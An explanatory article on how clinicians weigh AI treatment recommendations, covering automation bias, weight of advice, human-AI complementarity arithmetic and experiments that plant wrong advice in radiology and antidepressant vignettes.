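# How clinicians use AI recommendations when choosing treatments

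## What treatment choice is and how AI advice enters it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient while the clinician is still deciding. Older, simpler systems include rules in the record system that warn when two drugs interact. Newer systems learn from the records of thousands of patients or write answers to a doctor's questions, and some propose a treatment. The clinician can accept or reject the proposal, so the patient's treatment depends on how the clinician combines the software's advice with their own judgement. Most studies compare clinicians who have the advice with unaided clinicians, who decide the same cases without it. Developers hope for complementarity, in which clinician and software together do better than either does alone.

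Treatment choice means deciding what to do about a diagnosed problem, including which drug to give, at what dose, whether to operate, and whether to wait. Medical educators call this management, a term that also covers follow-up visits and further tests.

### Why a treatment is harder to mark right or wrong

Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) point out in *Management reasoning* that a diagnosis is usually correct or incorrect, while a patient's problem typically has several reasonable treatments. They add that a patient's preferences, the cost of a drug or the distance to a clinic should not affect the diagnosis. Clinicians nearly always have to prioritize among such factors when choosing a treatment.

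*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (Hartjes, Richir and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordinary case in which two treatments were both reasonable. A junior doctor has treated a man for a suspected kidney infection with an intravenous antibiotic, and the man is now well enough to switch to tablets. Laboratory results show that either ciprofloxacin or cotrimoxazole would work. The junior doctor leans towards ciprofloxacin. The supervisor prefers cotrimoxazole, because good practice is to limit the use of ciprofloxacin, but concedes that both drugs have merits. After talking to the patient, the junior doctor chooses ciprofloxacin, which has fewer side effects and interactions for this man. No further test could have settled the disagreement, because the junior doctor was thinking about this patient and the supervisor about antibiotic use in general.

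Outcomes do not settle whether a treatment choice was good either, because a patient can do badly after a sound choice or well after a careless one. An essay on the medical website CLOSLER raises this difficulty in discussing how to define a management error. Treatment also continues after the choice, as the clinician watches the patient and changes the plan.

Conflicts between treatment goals can sometimes be measured. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes how radiotherapy planners try to control the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it, within limits that vary with each patient's anatomy. A plan is Pareto-optimal if any improvement on one goal would make it worse on another. Many plans can be Pareto-optimal for the same patient. Choosing among them means deciding how much risk to the bowel or bladder to accept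 for a better chance of controlling the cancer, and the patient may have a view on that.

This complicates experiments, because experimenters need some way to score a choice. One solution is an expert-panel standard, in which specialists rate the options and experimenters score choices against those ratings. Another is the planted error, a recommendation that experimenters deliberately make wrong, usually so wrong that no reasonable specialist would defend it. They commonly put it in a vignette, a written case that stands in for a real patient.

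### The forms advice takes

The same knowledge can reach a clinician in quite different shapes.

- A single recommendation: for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the software proposes one dose of intravenous fluid and one dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.
- A ranked list: for a patient with chest pain, the software puts condition A and its treatment first at 76% likelihood, condition B and its treatment second at 13%, and a string of rarer conditions below.
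- A risk score for each option: for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, the screen gives the estimated chance of a stroke and of serious bleeding on each of two blood thinners, and on neither.
- An alert: a warning interrupts a doctor who is about to add an antibiotic that interacts with the patient's warfarin, the kind of check that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.
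- A chatbot's answer: a doctor types in a question about when to start HIV drugs in a patient who also has cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, and gets a paragraph back. Starting too early is the example of a harmful answer in *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease.
- A tradeoff exploration interface: a radiotherapy planner moves a slider towards a lower dose to the bowel and watches the dose to the tumour fall.

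The chest-pain list comes from an imagined case in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021). A junior doctor in a busy emergency department follows the top entry, condition A, but the patient turns out to have condition E, which makes the treatment for A very risky. The doctor's choice was understandable, since A was plausible and the department's guideline told staff to use the system. But a ranking by likelihood leaves out what happens if the top entry is wrong, which can matter more than the ranking when choosing a treatment. Holm and colleagues also suggest that junior staff might go along with the system because overruling it may feel much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

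### Ways of going wrong with one patient

Suppose a 34-year-old woman with newly diagnosed high blood pressure is trying to become pregnant. Ramipril is a common treatment, but it can harm a fetus. Labetalol is an accepted alternative.

Suppose the software recommends ramipril because nobody has entered her plans in the record, and her doctor prescribes it without asking about them. This is a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the software advised it. Or suppose the doctor chooses ramipril out of habit, and the software, which normally warns about drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, gives no warning. If the doctor assumes from this that the drug is safe and never asks about her plans, that is an omission error, which means failing to do something necessary because the software did not prompt it.

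Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself, can cause either mistake. Overreliance means following wrong advice, for whatever reason. Either can occur without the other. A doctor who asks about pregnancy, thinks hard about the answer and still wrongly agrees with the software has over-relied on it without showing automation bias. A doctor who accepts advice without considering the patient shows automation bias, but has not over-relied on the software if the advice is correct.

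Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Here the software recommends labetalol, and the doctor dismisses it because ramipril has always worked well enough.

Anchoring is subtler, because advice can shift a decision even when the doctor does not simply accept it. Suppose a doctor would have started labetalol at 100 milligrams twice a day, but the software proposes 400. The doctor thinks that is far too much and prescribes 200. The dose has still moved towards the software's proposal by 100 of the 300 milligrams between them. Psychologists call that share, here one third, the weight of advice. A clinician's own first idea can also act as an anchor, so unaided decisions are not a gold standard. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten videos of staged consultations and noted a reflexive choice of hydrochlorothiazide, another standard drug,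 for a patient with new high blood pressure.

This last point makes it harder to count the errors that advice causes. If a doctor would have wrongly prescribed ramipril anyway, and the software then recommends it, the software appears to have misled the doctor when it did not. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, therefore treats the "negative consultation", in which a clinician has the right answer before seeing the advice and a wrong one afterwards, as the clearest measure of automation bias.

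### Three meanings of expertise

Whether expertise protects a clinician from bad AI advice depends on what "expertise" means. It can mean how well the clinician does the task unaided, or years of practice, which is easier to collect by questionnaire. It can also mean familiarity with AI, either in general or with the specific system the clinician is using.

Skill and years of practice are related but distinct. Hartjes and colleagues argue that experienced prescribers remember a small set of treatments for each diagnosis and how earlier patients fared, so their first thought is more often right. They also warn that long practice can become routine, with a doctor prescribing the same drug for years after a better one becomes available. In radiotherapy, Baroudi and colleagues cite a comparison across institutions in which planners given identical dose objectives produced plans of widely varying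 quality. The planners' skill explained the variation, rather than their demographic characteristics or equipment. However, a second study they cite found that planners with more planning experience produced better plans.

Familiarity with a system may help people recognise its mistakes, or it may make them less watchful. Goddard describes one experiment in which people who knew a system well monitored it less closely. General training in AI does not guarantee that people will catch mistakes either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a trial in which wrong chatbot advice misled physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped.

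### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers were flying the plane, plotting fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults, and psychologists working with NASA wanted to know how this affected the crew's own checking. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights in automated cockpits. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they use a computer's cues as a mental shortcut instead of carefully gathering and weighing information themselves. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance were more likely to check the automation against other instruments.

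In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did flight-monitoring tasks on a computer. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges in front of them were always accurate. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events.

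Excessive trust in the aid does not explain this result, because the students who had it estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%. They also responded correctly to more events overall than students without it (88.67 against 83.68). The same pattern recurs in medicine, where advice helps on average but also causes errors that people would not have made alone.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is the main work linking research on automation bias to medicine. It is a systematic review, meaning a search of the whole literature by fixed rules. The reviewers went through 13,821 papers and kept 74, fewer than half of them from healthcare. Goddard's thesis reports the work in full and gives two estimates.

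One analysis pools four healthcare studies that compared people who received wrong computer output with people who worked without it. Those who received the wrong output were 26% more likely to make the error (risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). They made the error in 231 of 427 decisions, compared with 172 of 407 in the other group, so most of their mistakes would probably have happened anyway. Three of the studies were about reading electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, and the fourth was about nurses spotting errors in drug orders, so the estimate applies only indirectly to treatment choice. However, one electrocardiogram study also recorded treatment recommendations. Of the 56 junior doctors who saw a wrong computer reading, 17 recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

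The other estimate, of reversals, comes from four further studies, in which clinicians who started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Where Goddard also reports gains, they were larger than the reversals. In the study with the 6% rate, the software led doctors to the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases, and in another, with a 7% rate, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. None of the four had a control group for this measure, so some clinicians might have switched to a wrong answer on a second look even without a computer. The 11% comes from physicians using electronic information resources of their own choosing, which only loosely resemble software that recommends a treatment. Goddard's own experiment with general practitioners is closer to the subject, and it found reversals in 5.2% of prescribing cases.

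The review also listed conditions that seem to worsen the bias, including heavy workload, time pressure, complex tasks and trusting a system more than its reliability justifies. Clinicians followed wrong advice more often when the screen displayed it prominently. Giving information instead of a command appeared to help. Many of these findings rest on only one or two studies each, often from aviation, and the literature search ended in January 2010, long before doctors could consult chatbots.

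### What each kind of study can show

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When combining a judgement with advice should help, given stated assumptions | Whether clinicians behave as the assumptions require |
| Vignette experiment | Whether wrong advice causes wrong choices, because the experimenters control the advice | How often this happens on a ward, or whether patients come to harm |
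| Randomised trial | Whether access to the advice changes decisions or, with real patients, their health | Why it did so, unless the trial also records each step of the decision |
| Interface study | How a display changes what people look at, understand and choose | Whether the effect lasts once the display is routine |
| Observation of a system in use | How often clinicians accept or override advice under real pressure | What they would have chosen without it |
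| Survey or mock trial | What clinicians say they would do, and how jurors assign blame | What either group does when a real patient or a real verdict is at stake |

The bias could be weaker or stronger in practice than in vignette experiments, where experimenters plant many errors to have enough to analyse. Goddard's software was wrong 30% of the time, and Sánchez describes a mammography experiment with wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases, far more than systems in clinical use produce. People who see that many mistakes may grow suspicious, and people who rarely see one may stop looking for them. Sánchez also notes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm, so a trial that reports no harm may have been too small to find it.

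## How a judgement and a recommendation combine in theory

### Statistical rules and clinical judgement

Psychologists were comparing clinicians with formulas long before most doctors had a computer to advise them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of turning facts about a patient into a prediction. In the clinical method, a person considers the facts informally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the facts.

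Paul Meehl started the debate with a 1954 book, which found that simple statistical rules usually matched or beat psychologists' predictions about their patients. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies of human health and behaviour that had accumulated since. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods were about equally accurate.

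The usual reply is that clinicians have information that the rule doesn't use. Meehl himself gave the best-known example. A formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who hears that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, a rule that picks a blood thinner from age, weight and kidney function doesn't account for a patient living three hours from the clinic that would monitor the drug.

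Letting clinicians overrule a formula helps only if they can tell a decisive fact that the formula leaves out (a "broken leg") from a hunch. A doctor who overrules the formula for every patient who seems unusual will lose most of its advantage. Studies that compare clinicians with rules also don't measure how well clinicians do when they see the rule's answer and then make the final decision, which is the usual arrangement with decision support.

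### Moving part of the way towards the advice

When the decision is a number, such as a dose or a probability, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The doctor who planned to prescribe 100 milligrams of labetalol raised the dose to 200 after the software proposed 400. That increase was 100 of the 300 milligrams between the plan and the proposal, so the doctor gave the advice a weight of one third. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it entirely.

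The more accurate the adviser is relative to the doctor, the more weight the advice should get. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, explain that a weight of 0.5 is the natural benchmark when the adviser is a random member of the same population as the person deciding, because averaging the two estimates then gives the most accurate result. If neither party errs consistently in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is the variance (the average squared error) of the doctor's estimates divided by the sum of the two variances. A doctor whose errors are typically twice as large as the software's should therefore give the advice a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because doctor and software rely on the same laboratory results, the best weight rises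 to 1 and the doctor's own estimate adds nothing.

People generally move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets, mostly from outside medicine, and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Pálfi and colleagues cite an experiment closer to treatment, in which students without medical training chose drug doses to keep imaginary intensive-care patients stable. The students knew the advice was good and could watch the patients respond, yet they moved only 25% of the way towards it on average.

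Clinicians seem somewhat more receptive. Pálfi and colleagues gave British general practitioners vignettes of patients who might have bowel cancer, followed by an established risk calculator's estimate. On average the doctors weighted their own estimate and the calculator's about equally, and the calculator's influence did not fall much when the two estimates were far apart. This conflicts with an earlier interview study, in which some experienced doctors said they ignored the algorithm when it disagreed with them. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, doctors and nurses gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice a weight of 0.31. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians deciding whom to admit to intensive care moved 34% of the way towards a computer's rating,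 although their median trust in the computer models was only 4 out of 10.

An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway towards the advice, or that half ignored it and half adopted it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reports separately how often people changed their answers and how far they moved when they did. The weight of advice also doesn't show whether moving was a good idea, since a doctor can give a weight of 0.5 to advice that recommends a dangerous dose.

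### Switching between two treatments

Many treatment choices, such as whether to operate or wait, have no middle option. The clinician either keeps their first choice or switches to the AI's recommendation, and simple arithmetic shows when the clinician and the AI do better together than either does alone.

Suppose there are two options and one is right for each patient. The clinician alone picks it in 60% of cases and the AI in 80%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong about a patient whom the clinician gets wrong. Out of 100 patients, this gives:

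| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right at first** | 48 | 12 |
| **Clinician wrong at first** | 32 | 8 |

If the clinician never changes an answer the AI agrees with, advice can correct a mistake only for the 32 patients in the lower left cell and cause one only for the 12 in the upper right. Suppose the clinician switches to the AI's answer half the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The pair then gains 16 correct answers and loses 3.6, so it is right in 60 + 16 − 3.6 = 72.4% of cases.

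That is a large improvement on 60%, but a clinician who always followed the AI would be right in 80% of cases. Perfect switching, in which the clinician accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong, would give 92%. Switching can't help in the remaining 8% because the clinician's initial judgement and the AI's recommendation are both wrong.

To beat the AI, the pair must choose correctly for over 20 more patients than the clinician would alone. A clinician who accepts 30% of wrong advice would have to accept about 74% of right advice to do this. Even one who accepted no wrong advice would have to accept more than 62.5% of right advice. To beat the unaided clinician, a pair whose clinician accepts 30% of wrong advice needs to accept only a little over 11% of right advice.

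Complementarity therefore depends on the clinician's ability to tell good advice from bad. A clinician who switches to the AI's choice equally often whether it is right or wrong will always have an accuracy between 60% and 80%, however much they trust it. When the two disagree, the AI is right in 32 of 44 cases (73%), so a clinician with no further information should side with it every time. Doing otherwise is justified only if something, such as a fact missing from the record, helps the clinician distinguish the 12 cases where the AI is wrong from the 32 where it is right.

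### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming that the clinician and the AI make errors independently is optimistic, because they often work from the same record and may both miss an allergy that nobody entered. AI that learns from doctors' past prescriptions may also learn their habits. The next table keeps the clinician's accuracy at 60%, the AI's at 80%, and the switching rates at 50% and 30%, but varies how often both are wrong about the same patient.

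| Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair | Accuracy with perfect switching | Right advice the clinician must accept to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 100% | more than 65% |
| 8% (independent errors) | 72.4% | 92% | more than 74% |
| 15% | 71.0% | 85% | more than 86% |
| 20% | 70.0% | 80% | impossible |

The accuracy of the pair hardly changes down the table, but the potential for complementarity disappears. In the last row, the clinician is wrong about every patient whom the AI gets wrong, so cannot correct any of its errors. A less accurate AI can help a clinician more than a more accurate one if its errors overlap less with the clinician's.

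Agreement between clinician and AI is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, they initially agree on 56 of 100 patients and are right about 48 of those, or 86%. If both are wrong in 15% of cases, they agree on 70 and are right about 55, or 79%. That is slightly below the AI's accuracy across all patients, so the agreement gives the clinician no reason to feel reassured.

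### From a probability to a treatment

Mistakes in treatment rarely do equal harm, though this section has counted them equally so far. Suppose an AI's 20 errors per 100 patients are all missed cases of a serious disease, while the clinician's 40 are all unnecessary courses of a mild drug. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary course, the clinician does far less harm despite being wrong twice as often.

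The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treatment does more good than harm on average. It depends on the benefit of treating someone who has the disease (B) and the harm of treating someone who does not (H). If the probability of disease is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which is true when p exceeds H ÷ (H + B).

Two hypothetical patients have headaches that might come from giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness. The treatment is a long course of steroids, which can disturb sleep and mood. Software correctly estimates that each patient has a 20% probability of having the disease.

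- One patient regards the side effects as a nuisance and blindness as nine times worse. With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%, so the patient should start the steroids.
- The other took steroids years ago, remembers those months as among the worst of their life, and gives the harm three times as much weight. With H = 3 and B = 9, the threshold is 25%, so this patient should wait for more tests.

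A system that recommended steroids to everyone above 15% would give the second patient the wrong advice, even if its probability estimate were right. A study that treated the software's recommendation as the correct answer would class a doctor who overruled it as underreliant. The threshold also explains why better predictions sometimes don't change the treatment. If software corrects a doctor's estimate from 2% to 8%, the change does not cross either patient's threshold.

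Real choices usually involve more than one kind of harm and more than two options. When many plans are Pareto-optimal, more accurate predictions cannot determine which one to prefer. One response is to let the clinician decide how much weight each benefit and harm gets. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* was a small pilot study in which physicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They changed their treatment most often when they could set how much predicted benefit should count against side effects. The pilot was too small to settle much, and a change of treatment is not necessarily an improvement.

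### Whether pairs beat the better partner

The arithmetic suggests that a human with AI will easily beat the human alone but will struggle to beat the AI alone when the AI is stronger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each difference in performance into standard deviations, a measure known as Hedges' g.

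Combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on which was better: the combination beat the human by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a prescribing doctor does.

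One experiment tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so people identifying birds achieved most of the possible gain.

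Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and the arithmetic partly supports it. People who are more accurate than the AI would do worse if they switched to its answers indiscriminately, so the gain in the bird task must have come from telling good advice from bad. But the experiments did not measure that skill directly.

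They also found losses averaging 0.27 in tasks where people chose among set options, a form many treatment choices take. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, so a better division of labour might still help.

More capable AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone, as was dividing the work. AI agents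 searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors. The broad result still matches the earlier one, though almost all the studies are different.

Neither analysis is specific to medicine. Even if a clinician using AI performs worse than the AI alone, that is not always a reason to remove the clinician. Where law or ethics requires a clinician to decide, it matters more whether the clinician does better with the AI than without it. Whichever of the two scores higher on a benchmark may also know less about what the patient wants.

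### How radiologists combined AI with their own reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examined how 227 professional radiologists weigh AI advice, which averages across experiments cannot show. The task was mainly diagnosis, but the radiologists also said whether each abnormality needed treatment or follow-up. No treatment study has analysed this weighing in as much detail.

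The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. They gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI had learned from more than 200,000 X-rays but had no access to the clinical history.

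The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided readings was more accurate still. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history reduced the average distance between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%, which supports the old argument that clinicians have information the rule lacks. But radiologists did not improve on average when they were given the AI's predictions, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions.

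Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, but worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's prediction is nine times as likely when disease is present as when it is absent, and is entirely new evidence, the rule multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. On a logarithmic scale, this is the same as adding the radiologist's evidence and the AI's with a weight of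 1 on each. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers put a weight of 0.88 on their own reading and 0.26 on the AI. With those weights, the probability in the example rises to only 34%.

Underweighting alone would have left the radiologists better off with the AI than without it, since they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 40%, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, the radiologist may take it as further evidence of an abnormality and raise the estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow. Given how suspicious the shadow looked, 30% may be lower than one would expect if an abnormality were present, in which case the radiologist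 should lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, treating the prediction as independent moved the estimate in the opposite direction from accounting for the overlap, and accuracy fell in those cases.

The radiologists' choices about treatment or follow-up also imply a threshold for acting. The typical radiologist acted as though a false alarm were half as bad as a missed abnormality, which means acting once the probability of an abnormality passes one third.

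Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. That conclusion suits image classification better than treatment choice, which also depends on patient preferences that an image reader cannot judge. The AI they studied dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, and they leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. But a doctor who reads the same notes as a chatbot and then treats its agreement as a second opinion could make the same mistake about overlapping evidence.

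### Measuring reliance

Studies often report how frequently clinicians agreed with the AI, but agreement does not show that the AI influenced them. In the two-option example, the clinician would agree with the AI in 56% of cases without seeing its advice and in about 76% after seeing it.

The distortion is worse for wrong advice. Among the 20 patients about whom the AI is wrong, the clinician ends up wrong about 11.6, or 58%. Saying that clinicians followed 58% of wrong advice would overstate its effect, because they would have been wrong about 8 of those patients anyway. The advice caused only the other 3.6 errors, and Goddard's negative consultations include only these.

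A better measure uses the clinician's choices before and after the advice. Experimenters can then count how often clinicians abandon a wrong choice for right advice, and how often they abandon a right choice for wrong advice. Both rates are needed, because a clinician who always follows the advice scores perfectly on the first, and one who always rejects it scores perfectly on the second.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) used this sequence for two-option decisions, and showed advice only when it contradicted the first choice. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the model agreed with. This saved time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement, and the study could not measure the false reassurance that agreement can bring. The weight of advice also misses the effect of agreement. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients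 with schizophrenia take advice, excluded answers that already matched the advice, because following it and ignoring it would have looked the same.

Writing down a first choice may also make people reluctant to abandon it. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read the same cases with and without AI at least two weeks apart, so that they would be unlikely to remember their earlier answers. Comparing separate groups of clinicians avoids the problem, but it cannot show which clinicians changed their choice for which patient.

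### Changes with repeated use

A clinician may respond to advice differently in the first week of using it than in the sixth month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects that a single average would combine. For example, four groups of similar doctors might choose well at different rates in the same month: in 60% of cases for those who have never had the software, 72% for those using it for the first time, 66% for those who have had it all along, and 57% for those who have just lost it after long use.

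- The immediate effect is the difference that first use makes: 72 − 60, a gain of 12 points.
- The habituation effect compares long use with first use: 66 − 72, a loss of 6 points.
- The global effect compares always having the software with never having it: 66 − 60, a gain of 6 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the software with those who never had it: 57 − 60, a loss of 3 points, which would suggest that their own skills had declined.

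Habituation can worsen results for opposite reasons. Doctors may stop checking the advice before following it, or they may grow tired of it and stop reading it. Researchers cannot tell which has happened from the figures alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend also interviewing the doctors. Habituation can also improve results if doctors gradually learn where the software fails, but they may not learn this easily. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians deciding whether to give a treatment struggled to learn from results that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

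These changes create a problem for trials that randomly switch the advice on or off for each patient. A doctor who sees a patient without advice in such a trial has already used the software on others, so the trial no longer makes a comparison with doctors who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning doctors to have the software throughout, never to have it, or to start or stop at different times. This design can estimate all four effects, but it needs more doctors to measure the global effect with the same precision.

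A review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. An experiment that gives doctors a dozen vignettes in one sitting mostly measures how they respond to software that is new to them.

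## Experiments that plant errors in treatment advice

Hospital records rarely show how often wrong advice turns a good treatment choice into a bad one, so several research teams have planted errors in treatment advice and recorded what clinicians did.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Doctors often choose antidepressants by trial and error, and about a third of patients have not recovered after trying as many as four. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested whether software might help. They recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists, and showed each one 17 scenarios online. The scenarios reused five vignettes with different names and ages. Every patient had already tried one common antidepressant without success and had a medical condition that made some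 others unsuitable.

Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, the screen listed five drugs, with one highlighted at the top, and showed a predicted likelihood that the patient would stay on each drug. The researchers made up these predictions instead of using a real model.

To score the choices, five specialists in psychiatric drugs rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the researchers used the most common rating for each drug. The highlighted drug was one of the best in eight scenarios and a poor one in four. For a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for example, the wrong advice was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure. The predictions shown for the wrong drug were as favorable as those for the right one, but the four drugs listed below it were still reasonable.

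| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Right and wrong together | 0.356 |

A clinician who always chose the highlighted drug would have scored 0.667, because the researchers made two thirds of the recommendations right.

Wrong advice clearly lowered scores, while the small gain from right advice could have been chance. The gain and the loss cancelled out because right recommendations were twice as common as wrong ones. If only one recommendation in ten had been wrong and clinicians had responded the same way, their average score would have been about 0.376, slightly better than without advice. More surprisingly, they gained little from right advice even though they had a lot of room to improve.

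### Whether explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes

Developers often hope that an explanation will help a clinician notice when a recommendation is wrong. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by showing the same kinds of recommendation in four ways:

- with no explanation;
- with a placebo explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes;
- with a feature-based explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction;
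- with a heuristic-based explanation, which gave prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations made correct advice significantly more useful. When the advice was wrong, clinicians did worst with the feature-based explanation, the only one of the four conditions in which they scored significantly below the 0.357 they scored unaided.

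One possible reason for the lower score with the feature-based explanation is that a list of true facts about the patient makes a recommendation look tailored without showing why those facts favour the drug. A prescribing rule gives reasoning that the clinician can check. But the four scores for wrong advice did not differ significantly, and the margins of error for the feature-based explanation (0.214 to 0.310) and for no explanation (0.250 to 0.345) overlap widely. The experiment is better evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that one style of explanation led to worse decisions.

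### Who took part, and what the scores mean

Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar". Scores fell as familiarity rose (a correlation of −0.19), which suggests that this scepticism was unhelpful. People who ignore advice that is right two thirds of the time reject more good recommendations than bad ones. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident in their choices and rated the advice as more helpful, even though they followed it less often.

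The 5% figure is suspiciously low, since someone picking at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. A surprising 44% of clinicians said they were very or extremely familiar with machine learning. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked psychiatrists a similar question in a Canadian experiment, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, and only 6 of 74 chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media and word of mouth over two days in August 2019, offered a $20 gift card, and describe no check on credentials. If some respondents were careless or were not prescribers, the experiment probably understates how much real clinicians respond to advice, whether right or wrong.

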